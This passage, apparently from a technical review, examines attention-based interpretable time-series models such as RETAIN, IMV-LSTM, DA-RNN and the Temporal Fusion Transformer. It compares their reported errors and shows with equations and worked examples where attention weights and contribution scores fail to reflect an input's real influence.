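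Averaged over many windows, the posterior and the mixture weight may also differ less than in the example. If the target's values followed the density that the model predicts, the average posterior would equal the average mixture weight, because ∫ qₙ p(y) dy = ∫ πₙ p(y | n) dy = πₙ. A lasting gap between the two averages suggests that the predicted densities don't fit the data. Guo and Lin saw a shift on the Beijing data, where the posteriors for dew point were higher than its mixture weights and those for hours of rain were closer to zero. They took this as a correction that made the importance values more informative. But they had fixed the variance of every Gaussian at 1, which makes a poor fit more likely.

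Guo and colleagues measure the importance of time lags by simply averaging the attention weights. The temporal importance vector of variable n is Tⁿ = (1/M) Σₘ αₘⁿ. They avoided EM here to save computing time, since it would require a nested mixture with a latent choice of time step as well as variable. Temporal importance therefore doesn't reflect forecast accuracy. Because each variable's temporal weights sum to one, they also can't be used to compare the importance of a recent wind speed with that of a recent pressure reading. Each weight applies to a hidden state that may also carry information from earlier values of the same variable.

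The importance vector for SML, a dataset of indoor temperatures, assigns 0.34 to room humidity, 0.27 to carbon dioxide and 0.18 to room lighting. Each of the other 14 variables received less than 0.02. They include the room temperature's own past, at 0.017, which is surprising for a temperature sampled every minute.

A single vector for a whole dataset also cannot show how importance changes over time. Kurochkin (2020), in *Discovering long term dependencies in noisy time series data using deep learning*, trained convolutional networks on the same building's data and concluded that dependencies in real series vary, which makes an average importance map "useless", and that each time point should be examined separately. IMV-LSTM provides mixture weights for each forecast, but the posterior can be computed only once the true value is known.

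### Forecast errors in the 2019 paper

Guo and colleagues tested both versions on PM2.5, PLANT and SML. The windows were 20 time steps long for PLANT and 10 for the others. The table gives root-mean-square errors, averaged over five training runs. ARIMAX is a classical statistical model that predicts the target from its own past and other variables.

| Method | PM2.5 | PLANT | SML |
|---|---|---|---|
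| IMV-Tensor | 24.29 | 156.32 | 0.009 |
| IMV-Full | 24.47 | 157.32 | 0.015 |
| XGBoost | 25.28 | 164.10 | 0.017 |
| DA-RNN | 25.31 | 163.29 | 0.019 |
| ARIMAX | 42.51 | 225.54 | 0.060 |

The reported improvement of up to about 80% comes from comparing IMV-Tensor with weak baselines on SML. Compared with the best baseline on each dataset, IMV-Tensor's error was 4% lower on PM2.5 and PLANT and 47% lower on SML. The PM2.5 difference is about as large as the standard errors (0.45 for IMV-Tensor and 1.01 for XGBoost), so it may be chance. The PLANT difference is many times the standard errors. SML is small, with 3,200 time points for training and 537 for testing.

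Results conflict on which version of the gates is better. In Guo and Lin's experiments, MV-LSTM, whose gates take all variables as input, had errors 1 to 2% lower on all four datasets than a variant with an independent recurrent network for each variable, which is essentially IMV-Tensor. In the 2019 experiments, IMV-Tensor did better. The gap was under 1% on PM2.5 and PLANT, which suggests that those forecasts needed little interaction between variables beyond what the mixture weights provide.

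On a fourth dataset, minute-by-minute prices of 81 companies used to predict the NASDAQ 100 share index, IMV-Tensor's error was 0.09 and IMV-Full's was 0.27. IMV-Full may have overfitted. Even at the smallest size that Guo and colleagues tried, 10 numbers for each of the 82 series, it has about 2.2 million parameters for 35,100 training points, while IMV-Tensor has about 39,000 parameters. RETAIN came second with 0.12, though it did poorly on the other three datasets.

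### What later users found

The 2019 results did not include an ordinary LSTM, so they could not show whether separate rows help or harm accuracy. Yu, Si and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in a simple case in *Comparison of Deep Learning Models for LAI Simulation and Interpretable Hydrothermal Coupling*. They estimated leaf area, a measure of vegetation density, across China's Loess Plateau from soil moisture and temperature over 56 days. IMV-Tensor explained 81.7% of the variance on average, compared with 79.4% for an LSTM with the same number of hidden units and 68.2% for a network without recurrence. Its root-mean-square error was only 1.5% lower than the LSTM's.

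That small gain may not come from the separate rows. The LSTM predicted from its last hidden state alone, while IMV-Tensor could also use earlier ones through temporal attention. The data also had only two input variables, so the separate rows had little mixing to prevent. The result is better evidence that separating the variables did not worsen the forecasts here than that it improved them.

*MIMIC-IF* (2021) compared deep learning models for predicting in-hospital deaths using data from the intensive-care database MIMIC-IV, and IMV-LSTM was the most accurate.

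IMV-LSTM performs less well on synthetic series. In *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems*, Barić and Horvatić (2025) compared it with their own model, DCIts. DCIts is a convolutional network that computes a signed coefficient for every series and time lag and forecasts from the weighted sum. They chose IMV-LSTM as the main comparison because it had been the strongest interpretable model in their group's 2021 benchmark, and they reused eight datasets from that study. The table shows mean squared errors in thousandths, taken from the June 2026 version of their paper.

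| How the series arise | IMV-LSTM | DCIts |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 2.91 | 2.98 |
| Each series depends on its own past | 1.81 | 0.76 |
| The same, nonlinear | 0.125 | 0.062 |
| Two series depend on each other | 0.238 | 0.123 |
| One series drives all the others | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| The same, nonlinear | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Mixed positive and negative effects | 5.14 | 3.10 |
| One series switches the rules | 258 | 25.5 |

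IMV-LSTM had a lower error than DCIts only on the constant series, and by very little. Its error was ten times as large on the last dataset, where the value of one series determines which rule generates the next step. To predict that step, a model must change how it uses one variable depending on the value of another, which IMV-Tensor can do only through its mixture weights. The comparison somewhat favours DCIts, because most of these series follow linear rules and the version of DCIts in the table forecasts from a weighted sum of past values.

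Barić and Horvatić also varied the noise in the dataset where each series depends only on its own past. IMV-LSTM's error differed much more between training runs once noise affected more than 40% of time steps. Its error was about ten times that of DCIts when the noise variance rose above 1.

IMV-LSTM also struggled with long time lags. Kurochkin generated ten sets of noisy series with linear dependencies at lags of up to 250 steps, far longer than the windows in the 2019 paper. Kurochkin then identified the inputs each trained network relied on by searching for the smallest set that preserved its predictions, without using attention weights. For IMV-LSTM, this search found none of the true dependencies in eight of the ten sets, and 12.5% and 9.1% of them in the other two. It found none in any set for an ordinary LSTM, and between half and all of them for the best convolutional network. Networks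 that generalised poorly to new data also tended to miss the dependencies, so IMV-LSTM had probably failed to learn the long lags.

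## Related designs: where each places its weights

RETAIN and IMV-LSTM restrict the flow of information through the network so that each weight applies to something identifiable. Most related designs keep an ordinary LSTM and add weights before it, after it or inside its cell. Weights placed before the LSTM multiply actual measurements, but the whole LSTM then lies between them and the forecast. Placing the weights after the LSTM brings them closer to the forecast, but they then multiply hidden states that already mix variables and time steps.

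### DA-RNN's weights on the raw input

DA-RNN, one of the baselines for IMV-LSTM, has weights in both places. Qin, Song and colleagues (2017), in *A Dual-Stage Attention-Based Recurrent Neural Network for Time Series Prediction*, designed it to forecast a target series from its own past and from n other series, which they call driving series. An encoder LSTM processes the driving series over a window of T steps, and a decoder LSTM combines the encoder's hidden states with the target's past values to make the forecast.

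At each step t, the encoder scores every driving series k and turns the scores into weights:

eₜᵏ = v · tanh(W[hₜ₋₁; sₜ₋₁] + U xᵏ)

αₜ¹, …, αₜⁿ = softmax(eₜ¹, …, eₜⁿ)

Here xᵏ contains the values of series k over the whole window, hₜ₋₁ and sₜ₋₁ are the encoder's previous hidden state and memory, and v, W and U are learned parameters. The encoder then reads the scaled values αₜ¹xₜ¹, …, αₜⁿxₜⁿ instead of the original values.

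A weight of 0.3 on a share price therefore means that the LSTM receives 30% of that price. Whether this makes the price matter less depends on the LSTM's input matrix. Suppose two series both have the value 2.0. One has an attention weight of 0.6 and a matrix entry of 0.5, so it adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 2.0 = 0.6. The other has a weight of 0.3 and an entry of 1.5, so it adds 0.9, which is more despite having half the attention. Training adjusts the matrix and the attention together, and the training objective does not prevent one from compensating for the other.

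The target's own past enters the decoder directly and gets no input weight. So the input weights can't show whether the share prices mattered more than the index's last few values, which may well be the best predictors of its value a minute later.

Qin and colleagues measured how much each kind of attention adds to accuracy. The table gives root-mean-square errors for networks with 128 hidden units on the building-temperature (SML) and share-index (NASDAQ) data that Guo and colleagues later reused.

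| Attention in the network | SML | NASDAQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0252 | 1.00 |
| Over hidden states only | 0.0233 | 0.96 |
| Over inputs only | 0.0224 | 0.39 |
| Both | 0.0197 | 0.33 |

With 81 share prices as input, the input weights account for most of the improvement. Qin and colleagues also tested the weights by adding 81 shuffled copies of the prices, which carry no information about timing. A plot for one encoder step shows larger weights on the real prices than on the shuffled ones, and they report similar patterns at other steps. This is evidence that the weights separate useful series from noise, but not that they rank the useful series correctly. Adding the shuffled copies also raised the error from 0.33 to 0.42, though Qin and colleagues call the two results comparable.

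### Variable selection in the Temporal Fusion Transformer

In *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019) built a larger network, usually called TFT, that forecasts many steps ahead. It takes three groups of inputs: fixed facts such as a shop's city, series known only up to the present such as sales, and values known in advance such as holidays. Despite its name, TFT has an LSTM beneath its attention layer, and it weights the variables before both layers.

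For the past inputs at time t, the network converts each variable j into a vector ξₜʲ, joins all these vectors into one long vector Ξₜ, and computes

vₜ = softmax(GRN(Ξₜ, c))

ξ̃ₜ = Σⱼ vₜʲ GRNⱼ(ξₜʲ)

A GRN, or gated residual network, is a small network with a gate that can switch off its nonlinear part. The vector c summarises the inputs that do not change over time. Each variable has its own GRNⱼ, which the model reuses at every time step. The LSTM receives only the sum ξ̃ₜ.

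The selection weight vₜʲ is thus the share of variable j's processed vector in the sum at time t. Each GRN normalises its output, which keeps the vectors at similar sizes and makes the weights easier to compare than DA-RNN's. But a vector that hardly varies from one input to the next adds little more than a constant, even if its weight is large. The extreme case in Lim and colleagues' results is the identifier for the customer or the road, which is the only fixed input in their electricity and traffic datasets. Its weight is exactly 1.000, even if the network makes no use of it, because a softmax over a single item always gives 1.

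Weights from different groups of inputs aren't comparable, because each group's weights sum to one separately. In data on grocery sales, past sales had a median weight of 0.324 among eleven past inputs, and national holidays had a median weight of 0.220 among eight future inputs. These figures don't show that past sales mattered more than upcoming holidays.

Lim and colleagues summarise a variable's importance by the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its weights over the test set. These percentiles show how much the weights vary, which a single average, such as IMV-LSTM's importance vector, does not. When TFT forecast stock-market volatility, the weight on the future day of the month ranged from 0.069 at the 10th percentile to 0.913 at the 90th, with a median of 0.635.

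When Lim and colleagues replaced the component's input-dependent weights with trained constants, the error of the 90th-percentile forecasts rose by about 4% on average, so adapting the weights to the input helps accuracy. They did not test whether the variables with the largest weights had the most influence on the output. They judged the rankings by whether the top variables made intuitive sense.

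TFT remains in use. *Accelerated surrogate dynamics for dynamical, stochastic system evolution* (2026) uses it as a forecaster and presents its selection weights as a source of interpretability. *Quantum Temporal Fusion Transformer* (2025) keeps TFT's weighted sum.

### Weights on hidden states

DA-RNN's decoder applies temporal attention to the encoder's hidden states h₁ to h_T. With dₜ₋₁ and s′ₜ₋₁ for the decoder's own previous hidden state and memory, and a separate set of parameters, it scores each state as

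lₜⁱ = v · tanh(W[dₜ₋₁; s′ₜ₋₁] + U hᵢ)

Softmax turns the scores into weights βₜⁱ, and the decoder works from the weighted sum of the hidden states.

In an ordinary LSTM, a weight on h₃ covers at most the first three time steps. In DA-RNN, it can also cover later steps, because the input weights at every step depend on each series' values over the whole window. A price at step 10 can change the encoder's input at step 1, so a large β on an early step may reflect late data.

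TFT also weights the outputs of its LSTM. A standard transformer layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side. Each head transforms the items in its own way before weighting them, so no single weight describes a time step. In TFT the heads share one transformation, and the layer averages their weights:

Ã = (1/m) Σₕ Aₕ

where m is the number of heads. This gives one weight for each pair of time steps. However, a skip connection also carries the LSTM's output around the attention layer to the forecast, and anything that travels by this route leaves no trace in the weights.

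On the electricity and traffic data, the average weights peaked at one-day intervals, which fits the daily cycle in both series. For the S&P 500 share index, Lim and colleagues also measured how far each date's attention pattern was from the average pattern. This distance peaked in periods of high volatility, including the 2008 financial crisis. So the weights respond to the input, but the experiment doesn't test whether the highlighted days drove the forecasts.

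Medical and industrial researchers have combined recurrence and attention in similar ways. *RAIM* (Xu, Biswal and colleagues, 2018) presents a recurrent attention model for intensive-care monitoring data, including electrocardiogram waveforms. *Attention Mechanism for Multivariate Time Series Recurrent Model Interpretability* (Schockaert, Leperlier and Moawad, 2020) describes a model that forecasts the temperature of molten iron from 48 blast-furnace measurements. The model's attention weights cover only time steps, so the researchers added guided backpropagation, a gradient method, to trace each hidden state back to individual variables.

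They tested the combination on artificial series in which B followed A three hours later and D was constant. For forecasts of B three hours ahead, the method highlighted two earlier changes in A and nothing in D, which they count as correct. But under their rule, B three hours from now depends only on the current value of A. The current hidden state passes that value to the forecast without any attention weight, so it isn't clear that earlier changes in A were the right answer. D was also easy to rule out because it was constant.

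Several later networks, including DSTP-RNN, GeoMAN and STAM, elaborate on DA-RNN's two stages. In *TSEM*, Pham, Kuestenmacher and Ploeger (2022) compared these networks with RETAIN on 30 classification datasets. On one dataset of hand gestures, they also tested whether the attention maps marked the inputs that predictions depended on. STAM classified 81% of the gestures correctly and RETAIN 78%, but when they masked the input according to each map, STAM's map was among the worst at preserving the model's confidence. Good accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a faithful attention map. The accuracy rankings also call for some caution, because all eleven models scored 1% on a dataset of ten spoken digits, where guessing would give about 10%.

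### Attention inside the cell

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, started from a problem with post-hoc attribution. They measured importance by saliency, the size of the gradient of the output S with respect to the input at step t. By the chain rule,

∂S/∂xₜ = ∂S/∂h_T · (∂h_T/∂h_T₋₁ ⋯ ∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ) · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ

The bracket contains one factor for every later time step. If the terms involving the recurrent weight matrices approach zero, Ismail and colleagues approximate each factor as oₜ ⊙ (1 − tanh²(cₜ)) ⊙ fₜ. All three parts lie between 0 and 1, so the product shrinks with every step. The approximation exaggerates the decay, because only the forget gates multiply from step to step along the LSTM's memory. Even so, if every forget gate is 0.9, an effect from hour 3 shrinks by a factor of 0.9⁴⁵ by hour 48, to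 about 0.9% of its original size.

Their solution gives early inputs a shorter route. At each step t, the cell computes weights over all the input vectors so far, which form the rows of a matrix Xₜ:

Aₜ = softmax(W₂ tanh(W₁Xₜᵀ))

Mₜ = AₜXₜ

The weighted inputs Mₜ then replace xₜ in the LSTM's equations. Each weight applies to all the variables at a time step, and the cell computes a new set of weights at every step, so no single weight measures how much hour 3 mattered. Ismail and colleagues therefore explain predictions with gradients instead of these weights. The new architecture is meant to make the gradients more reliable.

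To test this, they generated noise with 100 variables and 100 time steps and added or subtracted a block of ones, depending on the class. A network had to identify the class, and its saliency map should highlight the block. The table gives the overlap between saliency and input values, from 0 to 1, with classification accuracy in brackets. Even a good map scores well below 1 because the input values include the noise.

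| Position of the block | Plain LSTM | Attention over hidden states | Input-cell attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 30 | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.048 (100%) | 0.103 (100%) |
| Steps 30 to 70 | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.048 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) |
| Steps 70 to 100 | 0.019 (100%) | 0.045 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |
| Different in each sample | 0.000 (49.1%) | 0.060 (100%) | 0.104 (77.6%) |

With the early block, the plain LSTM was barely better than guessing, so it had not learned to use the block, and a saliency map that leaves the block out is correct. The middle block gives stronger evidence that saliency can miss inputs the model uses. There the LSTM classified 98.6% of samples correctly, which it could only do by using the block, but its saliency map still missed it. Input-cell attention's saliency overlapped most with the block throughout, but the model lost accuracy when the block's position varied.

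A more realistic test used brain scans of volunteers who performed a task and then rested. The networks had to identify the task. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance. Yet more than 70% of the inputs in the LSTM's top tenth by saliency came from the rest period, and removing that top tenth lowered its accuracy by only 2%. Removing the inputs that the input-cell network ranked highest lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The LSTM was therefore relying on earlier inputs that its gradient-based saliency ranked too low.

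Researchers sometimes check attention weights against gradients, but if the two disagree about early time steps in an LSTM, the fault may be in the gradients. This is less of a problem for RETAIN because its final sum connects every visit directly to the output.

### Weights with a stated uncertainty

All these networks report a weight as a single number, with no indication of how uncertain it is. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction*, modified RETAIN so that it computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each attention score, both of which depend on the patient's record x. It then draws the score from a Gaussian and converts it into a weight:

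z ~ N(μ(x), σ²(x))

a = π(z)

As in RETAIN, π is softmax for visits and tanh for the entries of β. The model repeats the draw several times and averages the predictions. It also switches off random parameters on each repetition (dropout) to reflect uncertainty about the parameters.

An earlier kind of random attention made each weight either 0 or 1. If the probability of a 1 is μ, the variance is μ(1 − μ), so a mean weight near 0.5 always has high variance. The Gaussian lets the mean and variance vary separately. A large σ also tends to bring the average weight closer to 0. For example, a score of 1 gives a weight of tanh(1) = 0.76, but if three draws around a mean of 1 are 0, 1 and 2, the weights are 0, 0.76 and 0.96, which average 0.58.

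Training sets σ to whatever level of noise helps the predictions, so σ is not a margin of error on a variable's importance. Objectives of this kind usually include a term that pulls the random scores towards a preset distribution, but Heo and colleagues set the two distributions equal, so that term vanishes and does not constrain σ. They tested whether the predicted risks were well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and whether the model could avoid errors by declining to answer. Both tests concern uncertainty about the prediction, not about the weights. Heo and colleagues compared the weights with clinicians' interpretations.

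### One small network per variable

An additive model avoids the problem of interpreting weights by not mixing the variables at all:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, g is a fixed function that converts it to a suitable scale, and each fᵢ is a small neural network that takes one variable. If xᵢ changes from 2 to 3 and the other variables stay the same, the sum changes by exactly fᵢ(3) − fᵢ(2), whatever their values. So a plot of fᵢ shows the variable's full influence on the output, as defined earlier. But the model can't represent interactions, such as the one in the coin-flip example.

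*FocusLearn* (Su, Kloukinas and d'Avila Garcez, 2024) adds recurrence to this design, but only for training. An LSTM with an attention layer picks the most relevant variables, ten in the main experiments. The attention weights also scale the starting parameters of each variable's small network. After training, Su and colleagues discard the LSTM and attention layer and make predictions with the small networks alone. The attention weights therefore don't show how the model made any particular prediction, though they helped determine which variables it can use.

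On air-pollution data, FocusLearn's percentage error was 0.264, compared with 0.294 for an LSTM and 0.522 for a standard neural additive model. On brain recordings with two classes, FocusLearn was right 82% of the time and the LSTM 50%, which suggests that the LSTM had learned nothing. Su and colleagues also used FocusLearn to predict whether it would rain the next day. Its accuracy fell from 85% with ten weather variables to less than half that with all 21, which is worse than always giving the more common answer and raises doubts about the training procedure.

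Su and colleagues tested accuracy and presented the explanations as plots. The plots match the model exactly, but how well they describe the world is an open question. In one plot, the effect of sulphur dioxide on predicted particle pollution falls sharply above 320 micrograms per cubic metre. Su and colleagues point out that the data contain few readings above 100, so the fall may be an artefact of training.

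### CVTA and its erasure test

Joshi and Hauskrecht did test their explanations. In CVTA, their non-recurrent model from 2026, one attention layer combines the variables' latest values and another combines their recent slopes. The forecast for a variable is

ŷ = latest value + adjustment from values + adjustment from slopes

In one example, a patient's last creatinine reading was 8.89, and the model added 0.37 and 0.08 to forecast 9.34. The attention weights affect the two adjustments, which total 0.45, but the 8.89 enters the forecast unweighted.

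The weights depend on which variable the model is forecasting, which variables have been measured, and the time from each measurement to the forecast. They don't depend on the measured values. This avoids the gap in RETAIN's contribution scores, which leave out a code's effect on the weights. But it also means that two patients with the same variables measured at the same times get the same weights, even if one has dangerously high lactate and the other has normal lactate.

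Joshi and Hauskrecht tested the attention weights by setting the three largest to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to one. On a public intensive-care dataset, this raised the squared error by 0.0417, about 18 times the model's normal error of 0.0023. Doing the same to the three smallest weights changed the error by about 0.00001. They conclude that the weights are faithful.

The large increase shows that the forecasts depend on the variables with the most attention. The tiny change from erasing the variables with the least attention is less informative, because deleting a weight that is already close to zero can hardly alter a weighted sum. They did not report the effect of erasing three random variables, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from disturbing the attention layer at all. The test also does not show whether the variables are ordered correctly within the top three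 or in the middle of the ranking.

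## What the equations guarantee and what they leave out

The equations of RETAIN and IMV-LSTM are simple enough that we can check by hand whether an importance score has to match an input's influence on the output. Choi and colleagues claim that RETAIN's contribution scores are additive, and also that the input with the highest contribution is the one whose change would move the prediction most. The second claim is true only if the weights α and β stay the same when the input changes, and in a trained model they generally don't.

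### The part of RETAIN's derivative that the scores omit

Let s be RETAIN's output before σ, and let uⱼ = W(βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ) be what visit j adds before α scales it, so that s = Σⱼ αⱼuⱼ + b. The RETAIN paper stops at the contribution score and does not differentiate the weights. Applying the product and chain rules to its equations gives the full effect of a small change in code k at visit i:

∂s/∂xᵢₖ = αᵢW(βᵢ ⊙ W_emb[:,k]) + Σⱼ≤ᵢ αⱼ(uⱼ − ū) ∂eⱼ/∂xᵢₖ + Σⱼ≤ᵢ αⱼW(∂βⱼ/∂xᵢₖ ⊙ vⱼ)

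ū = Σⱼ αⱼuⱼ is the weighted average of what the visits add. The part before the sums is the direct term, the same coefficient as in the contribution score. The sum with ∂eⱼ is the α term, which is positive if the input shifts attention towards visits that add more than this average. The sum with ∂βⱼ is the β term, the effect of changing the weights applied to the embeddings' entries. The contribution score leaves out both sums.

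Both run over visit i and every earlier visit, because RETAIN processes each record in reverse order and a new visit can change the weights on all the earlier ones.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives the exact gradient of a text model with one attention layer and no recurrence. Like RETAIN's gradient, it has a direct term and a term with the difference between an item's value and the weighted average. In the text model, a word can change only its own attention score, so each attention head has one difference term per word. RETAIN's gradient also has a difference term for every older visit, plus the β term.

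An invented example shows how large the omission can be. A patient has two visits and one variable, which is x₁ = 3 at the older visit and x₂ = 1 at the newer one. The product of W, β and the embedding is 1 at both visits, and there is no bias. The attention scores are e₁ = 2x₂ and e₂ = 0, so the newer value determines how much weight the older visit gets.

| | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the older visit | 0.88 | 0.50 |
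| Weight on the newer visit | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Contribution of x₁ | 2.64 | 1.50 |
| Contribution of x₂ | 0.12 | 0 |
| Output | 2.76 | 1.50 |

Setting x₂ to zero lowers the output by 1.26, about ten times its contribution score of 0.12. For a small change in x₂, the direct term is 0.12 and the α term is 0.42. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by exactly its score, 2.64, because x₁ does not affect the weights here.

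A contribution score can also have the wrong sign. If e₁ is −2x₂ instead, x₂ has a contribution score of +0.88, but setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 1.24 to 1.50. With the original e₁, setting the newer visit's value to zero lowers the output, but deleting the visit raises it from 2.76 to 3.00 because the softmax then gives the older visit a weight of 1.

The influence missing from a code's own score appears as changes in the other scores when the code is removed. RETAIN's scores and the bias always add up to the output, so removing a code changes the output by the code's own score plus the total change in all the other scores. In the table, removing x₂ lowers the output by 1.26, of which 0.12 is the score of x₂ and 1.14 is the drop in the score of x₁.

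This happens in Choi and colleagues' case study. They added two heart drugs to a patient's record, and the predicted risk of heart failure fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. The drugs had negative scores, but the positive scores of heart-valve disease and an irregular heartbeat at the last visit also shrank, so part of the drugs' effect on the prediction appears in the scores of other codes.

Choi and colleagues also fed the same patient's visits to the model in reverse order, and the risk fell to 9.0%. The final sum contained the same embeddings, so the entire fall came from changes in α and β. On the scale where scores add up, reversing the order changed the output by 1.20, while adding the drugs changed it by 0.17. This is only one patient, but the result fits their description of the design, which is to "delegate a considerable portion of the prediction responsibility" to the process that generates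 the weights.

Contribution scores in variants of RETAIN also leave out the inputs' effect on the weights. Kwon and colleagues write that each input vector in RetainEX has a linear relationship with the contribution score, but this again holds only for fixed weights. Since RetainEX reads the record in both directions, any visit can change the weights on any other. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020), which adapted RETAIN to forecast blood glucose, found no benefit from reading backwards. If the networks read forwards, older measurements affect the weights on newer ones. In the version of RETAIN with timestamps, the dates enter only the networks that compute the weights, so they have no contribution score, however much they affect the prediction.

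### A visit's weight without its contents

Some users report only α, often as a heat map over visits. This also leaves out β, the embeddings and W, which the contribution score includes. Suppose two visits have α = (0.8, 0.2) and β = (0.1, 0.8), and the embeddings and W are all 1. The first visit has four times the attention of the second, but the second contributes twice as much because the products of α and β are 0.08 and 0.16.

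Lopardo and colleagues make the same point about their text model. If the final layer maps a word's value to zero, the word contributes nothing to the sum, whatever its attention weight. A word with a positive weight can also have a negative effect. RETAIN's contribution score avoids both problems because it includes β, the embedding and W.

The score has a weakness when the inputs are continuous measurements. It is a coefficient times the measured value, so it depends on where the scale puts zero. With a coefficient of 0.5, a normal temperature of 37 °C scores 18.5 if the input is the temperature itself and 0 if it is the deviation from 37 °C. Both scores are valid as part of a sum, but only the one based on the deviation makes sense as a measure of whether the temperature was a cause for concern.

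### Why adding up is not enough

RETAIN belongs to a wider class of models that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) analysed in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. These models have the form

f(x) = θ₁(x)x₁ + θ₂(x)x₂ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ

which looks like a linear regression, except that a neural network computes the coefficients from the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that without further constraints such a model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no more interpretable.

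Contributions can add up to a model's output exactly and still give credit to an irrelevant input. For any function f of two nonzero inputs, set θ₁ = f(x)/(2x₁) and θ₂ = f(x)/(2x₂). The contributions θ₁x₁ and θ₂x₂ then add up to f(x), and each input gets half the credit, even if f(x) = x₁, which doesn't depend on x₂.

RETAIN's coefficients are more constrained, because α and β have a limited range and all codes at a visit share them. Within those limits, though, training optimizes the coefficients for accurate predictions, whether or not they assign credit correctly.

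Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, showed that attention can use this kind of freedom. They trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The network that set the weights read the whole review but could place weight only on the first five words and four filler tokens, the letters A to D, which were the same in every review. The fillers carried no information, so a good explanation would give them little weight.

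When the model simply summed the weighted words, the fillers got 68.3% of the attention in positive reviews and 93.5% in negative ones. In positive reviews, almost all of that attention went to A, while in negative reviews it was spread over B, C and D. The attention network had classified each review from the full text and passed the result on through its choice of filler. Bai and colleagues call this a combinatorial shortcut. With a more complex network after the attention layer, the fillers still got 17.0% of the attention in positive reviews and 85.2% in negative ones.

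RETAIN's equations allow the same thing. The model could give a routine blood test in January a high score whenever a heart-valve diagnosis follows in June, and the blood test would then get credit that belongs to the diagnosis. Experiments would have to show whether trained RETAIN models do this.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's remedy is to make the coefficients change slowly, so that the model behaves like a linear one in the neighbourhood of each input. When the model works directly on the raw inputs, they add to the training loss a penalty proportional to

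‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

For RETAIN, the difference inside the bars would be exactly the α and β terms of the full derivative, so the penalty would push the model towards scores that match its local behaviour, but would reduce its accuracy somewhat. Even if the penalty were zero at a patient's actual record, a score could differ from the effect of removing a whole diagnosis, because removal changes the input from 1 to 0 and the coefficients may change between those values.

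### IMV-LSTM's gates and mixture weights

Guo and colleagues designed IMV-LSTM so that each row of the hidden state "encapsulates information exclusively from a certain variable". This is true of IMV-Tensor but not of IMV-Full, whose gates take all the variables as input.

In the coin-flip problem, the target is 1 if coins A and B differ. Suppose one entry in A's row is active when A shows heads and another when A shows tails. The gates let the heads entry through only if B shows tails, and the tails entry only if B shows heads. A's row then contains the complete answer, and IMV-Full can put nearly all the mixture weight on A. The importance vector would be close to 1 for A and 0 for B, though turning over either coin reverses the prediction. B's row could contain the answer instead, so another training run might produce the opposite ranking.

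IMV-Tensor prevents this, but its mixture weights still depend on all the variables. Guo and colleagues don't derive a variable's effect on the output, but it follows from their equations. For any past value xᵏ of variable k,

∂ŷ/∂xᵏ = πₖ [∂μₖ/∂xᵏ + (μₖ − ŷ) ∂v(uᵏ)/∂xᵏ]

The mixture weight πₖ multiplies the whole expression, but the bracketed term matters just as much. It contains the responses of the variable's own forecast, μₖ, and of its score, v(uᵏ).

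Suppose one variable has a mixture weight of 0.7 and a forecast that is always 5. Another has a weight of 0.3 and a forecast that rises from 2 to 8 when its value changes. If the weights stay the same, this change raises the output from 4.1 to 5.9. Changing the first variable's value has no effect on the output if its score is also constant, even though its weight is larger.

Using the posterior instead of the mixture weight does not solve this. If the target is 5, the second variable forecasts 8, and both standard deviations are 1, the first variable's posterior is 0.995. The first variable gets nearly all the importance because its forecast was right, even though that forecast never responds to the variable's own data.

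A mixture weight close to zero is more informative, because a small change in the variable will then have little effect unless the bracket is very large. A large change can still have a large effect by raising the weight. In a two-variable model, scores of 0 and −4 give the second variable a weight of 0.02. If a storm raises that variable's score to 4, its weight becomes 0.98 and the prediction comes almost entirely from its forecast. A variable that matters only in rare conditions can therefore have a low average importance and still determine the forecasts that people care about most.

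The temporal weights may have no effect on a variable's forecast, because the forecasting layer also receives that variable's last hidden state directly and could rely on it alone.

### Hidden states, fixed totals and correlated inputs

Three further limits apply to attention weights in recurrent networks generally, though not equally to every design. The most familiar is that a hidden state already contains information from earlier steps, which affects IMV-LSTM's temporal weights but not RETAIN's final sum.

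Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, suspected that this mixing was why attention in their text models agreed poorly with gradients. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. The average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks with an LSTM that processed the text in both directions, and from 0.48 to 0.84 when they replaced the LSTM with a layer that processed each word separately.

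Some of that improvement is automatic, because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. In the simpler model, each word's gradient is therefore its attention weight times another factor. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) retains the LSTM but adds ways to keep each hidden state close to its input word, so that a weight on the state is more nearly a weight on the word.

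The second limit is that softmax makes the weights sum to one even if nothing in the record is relevant. If a patient has two equally informative visits, each gets a weight of 0.5, but if the patient has a hundred, each gets 0.01. The weights therefore give each visit's share within one record and can't be compared between patients whose records differ in length.

Because the weights have a fixed total, an item can also change the output when its own contribution is zero. Clinical data are often scaled so that each variable's average is 0. In RETAIN, an hour of entirely average readings then has a zero embedding, so all its contribution scores are zero, but it still takes a share of α. Suppose two hours have weights of 0.5 and each would add 3 before weighting, so the output is 3. If an average hour is added and all three get equal weight, the output falls to 2.

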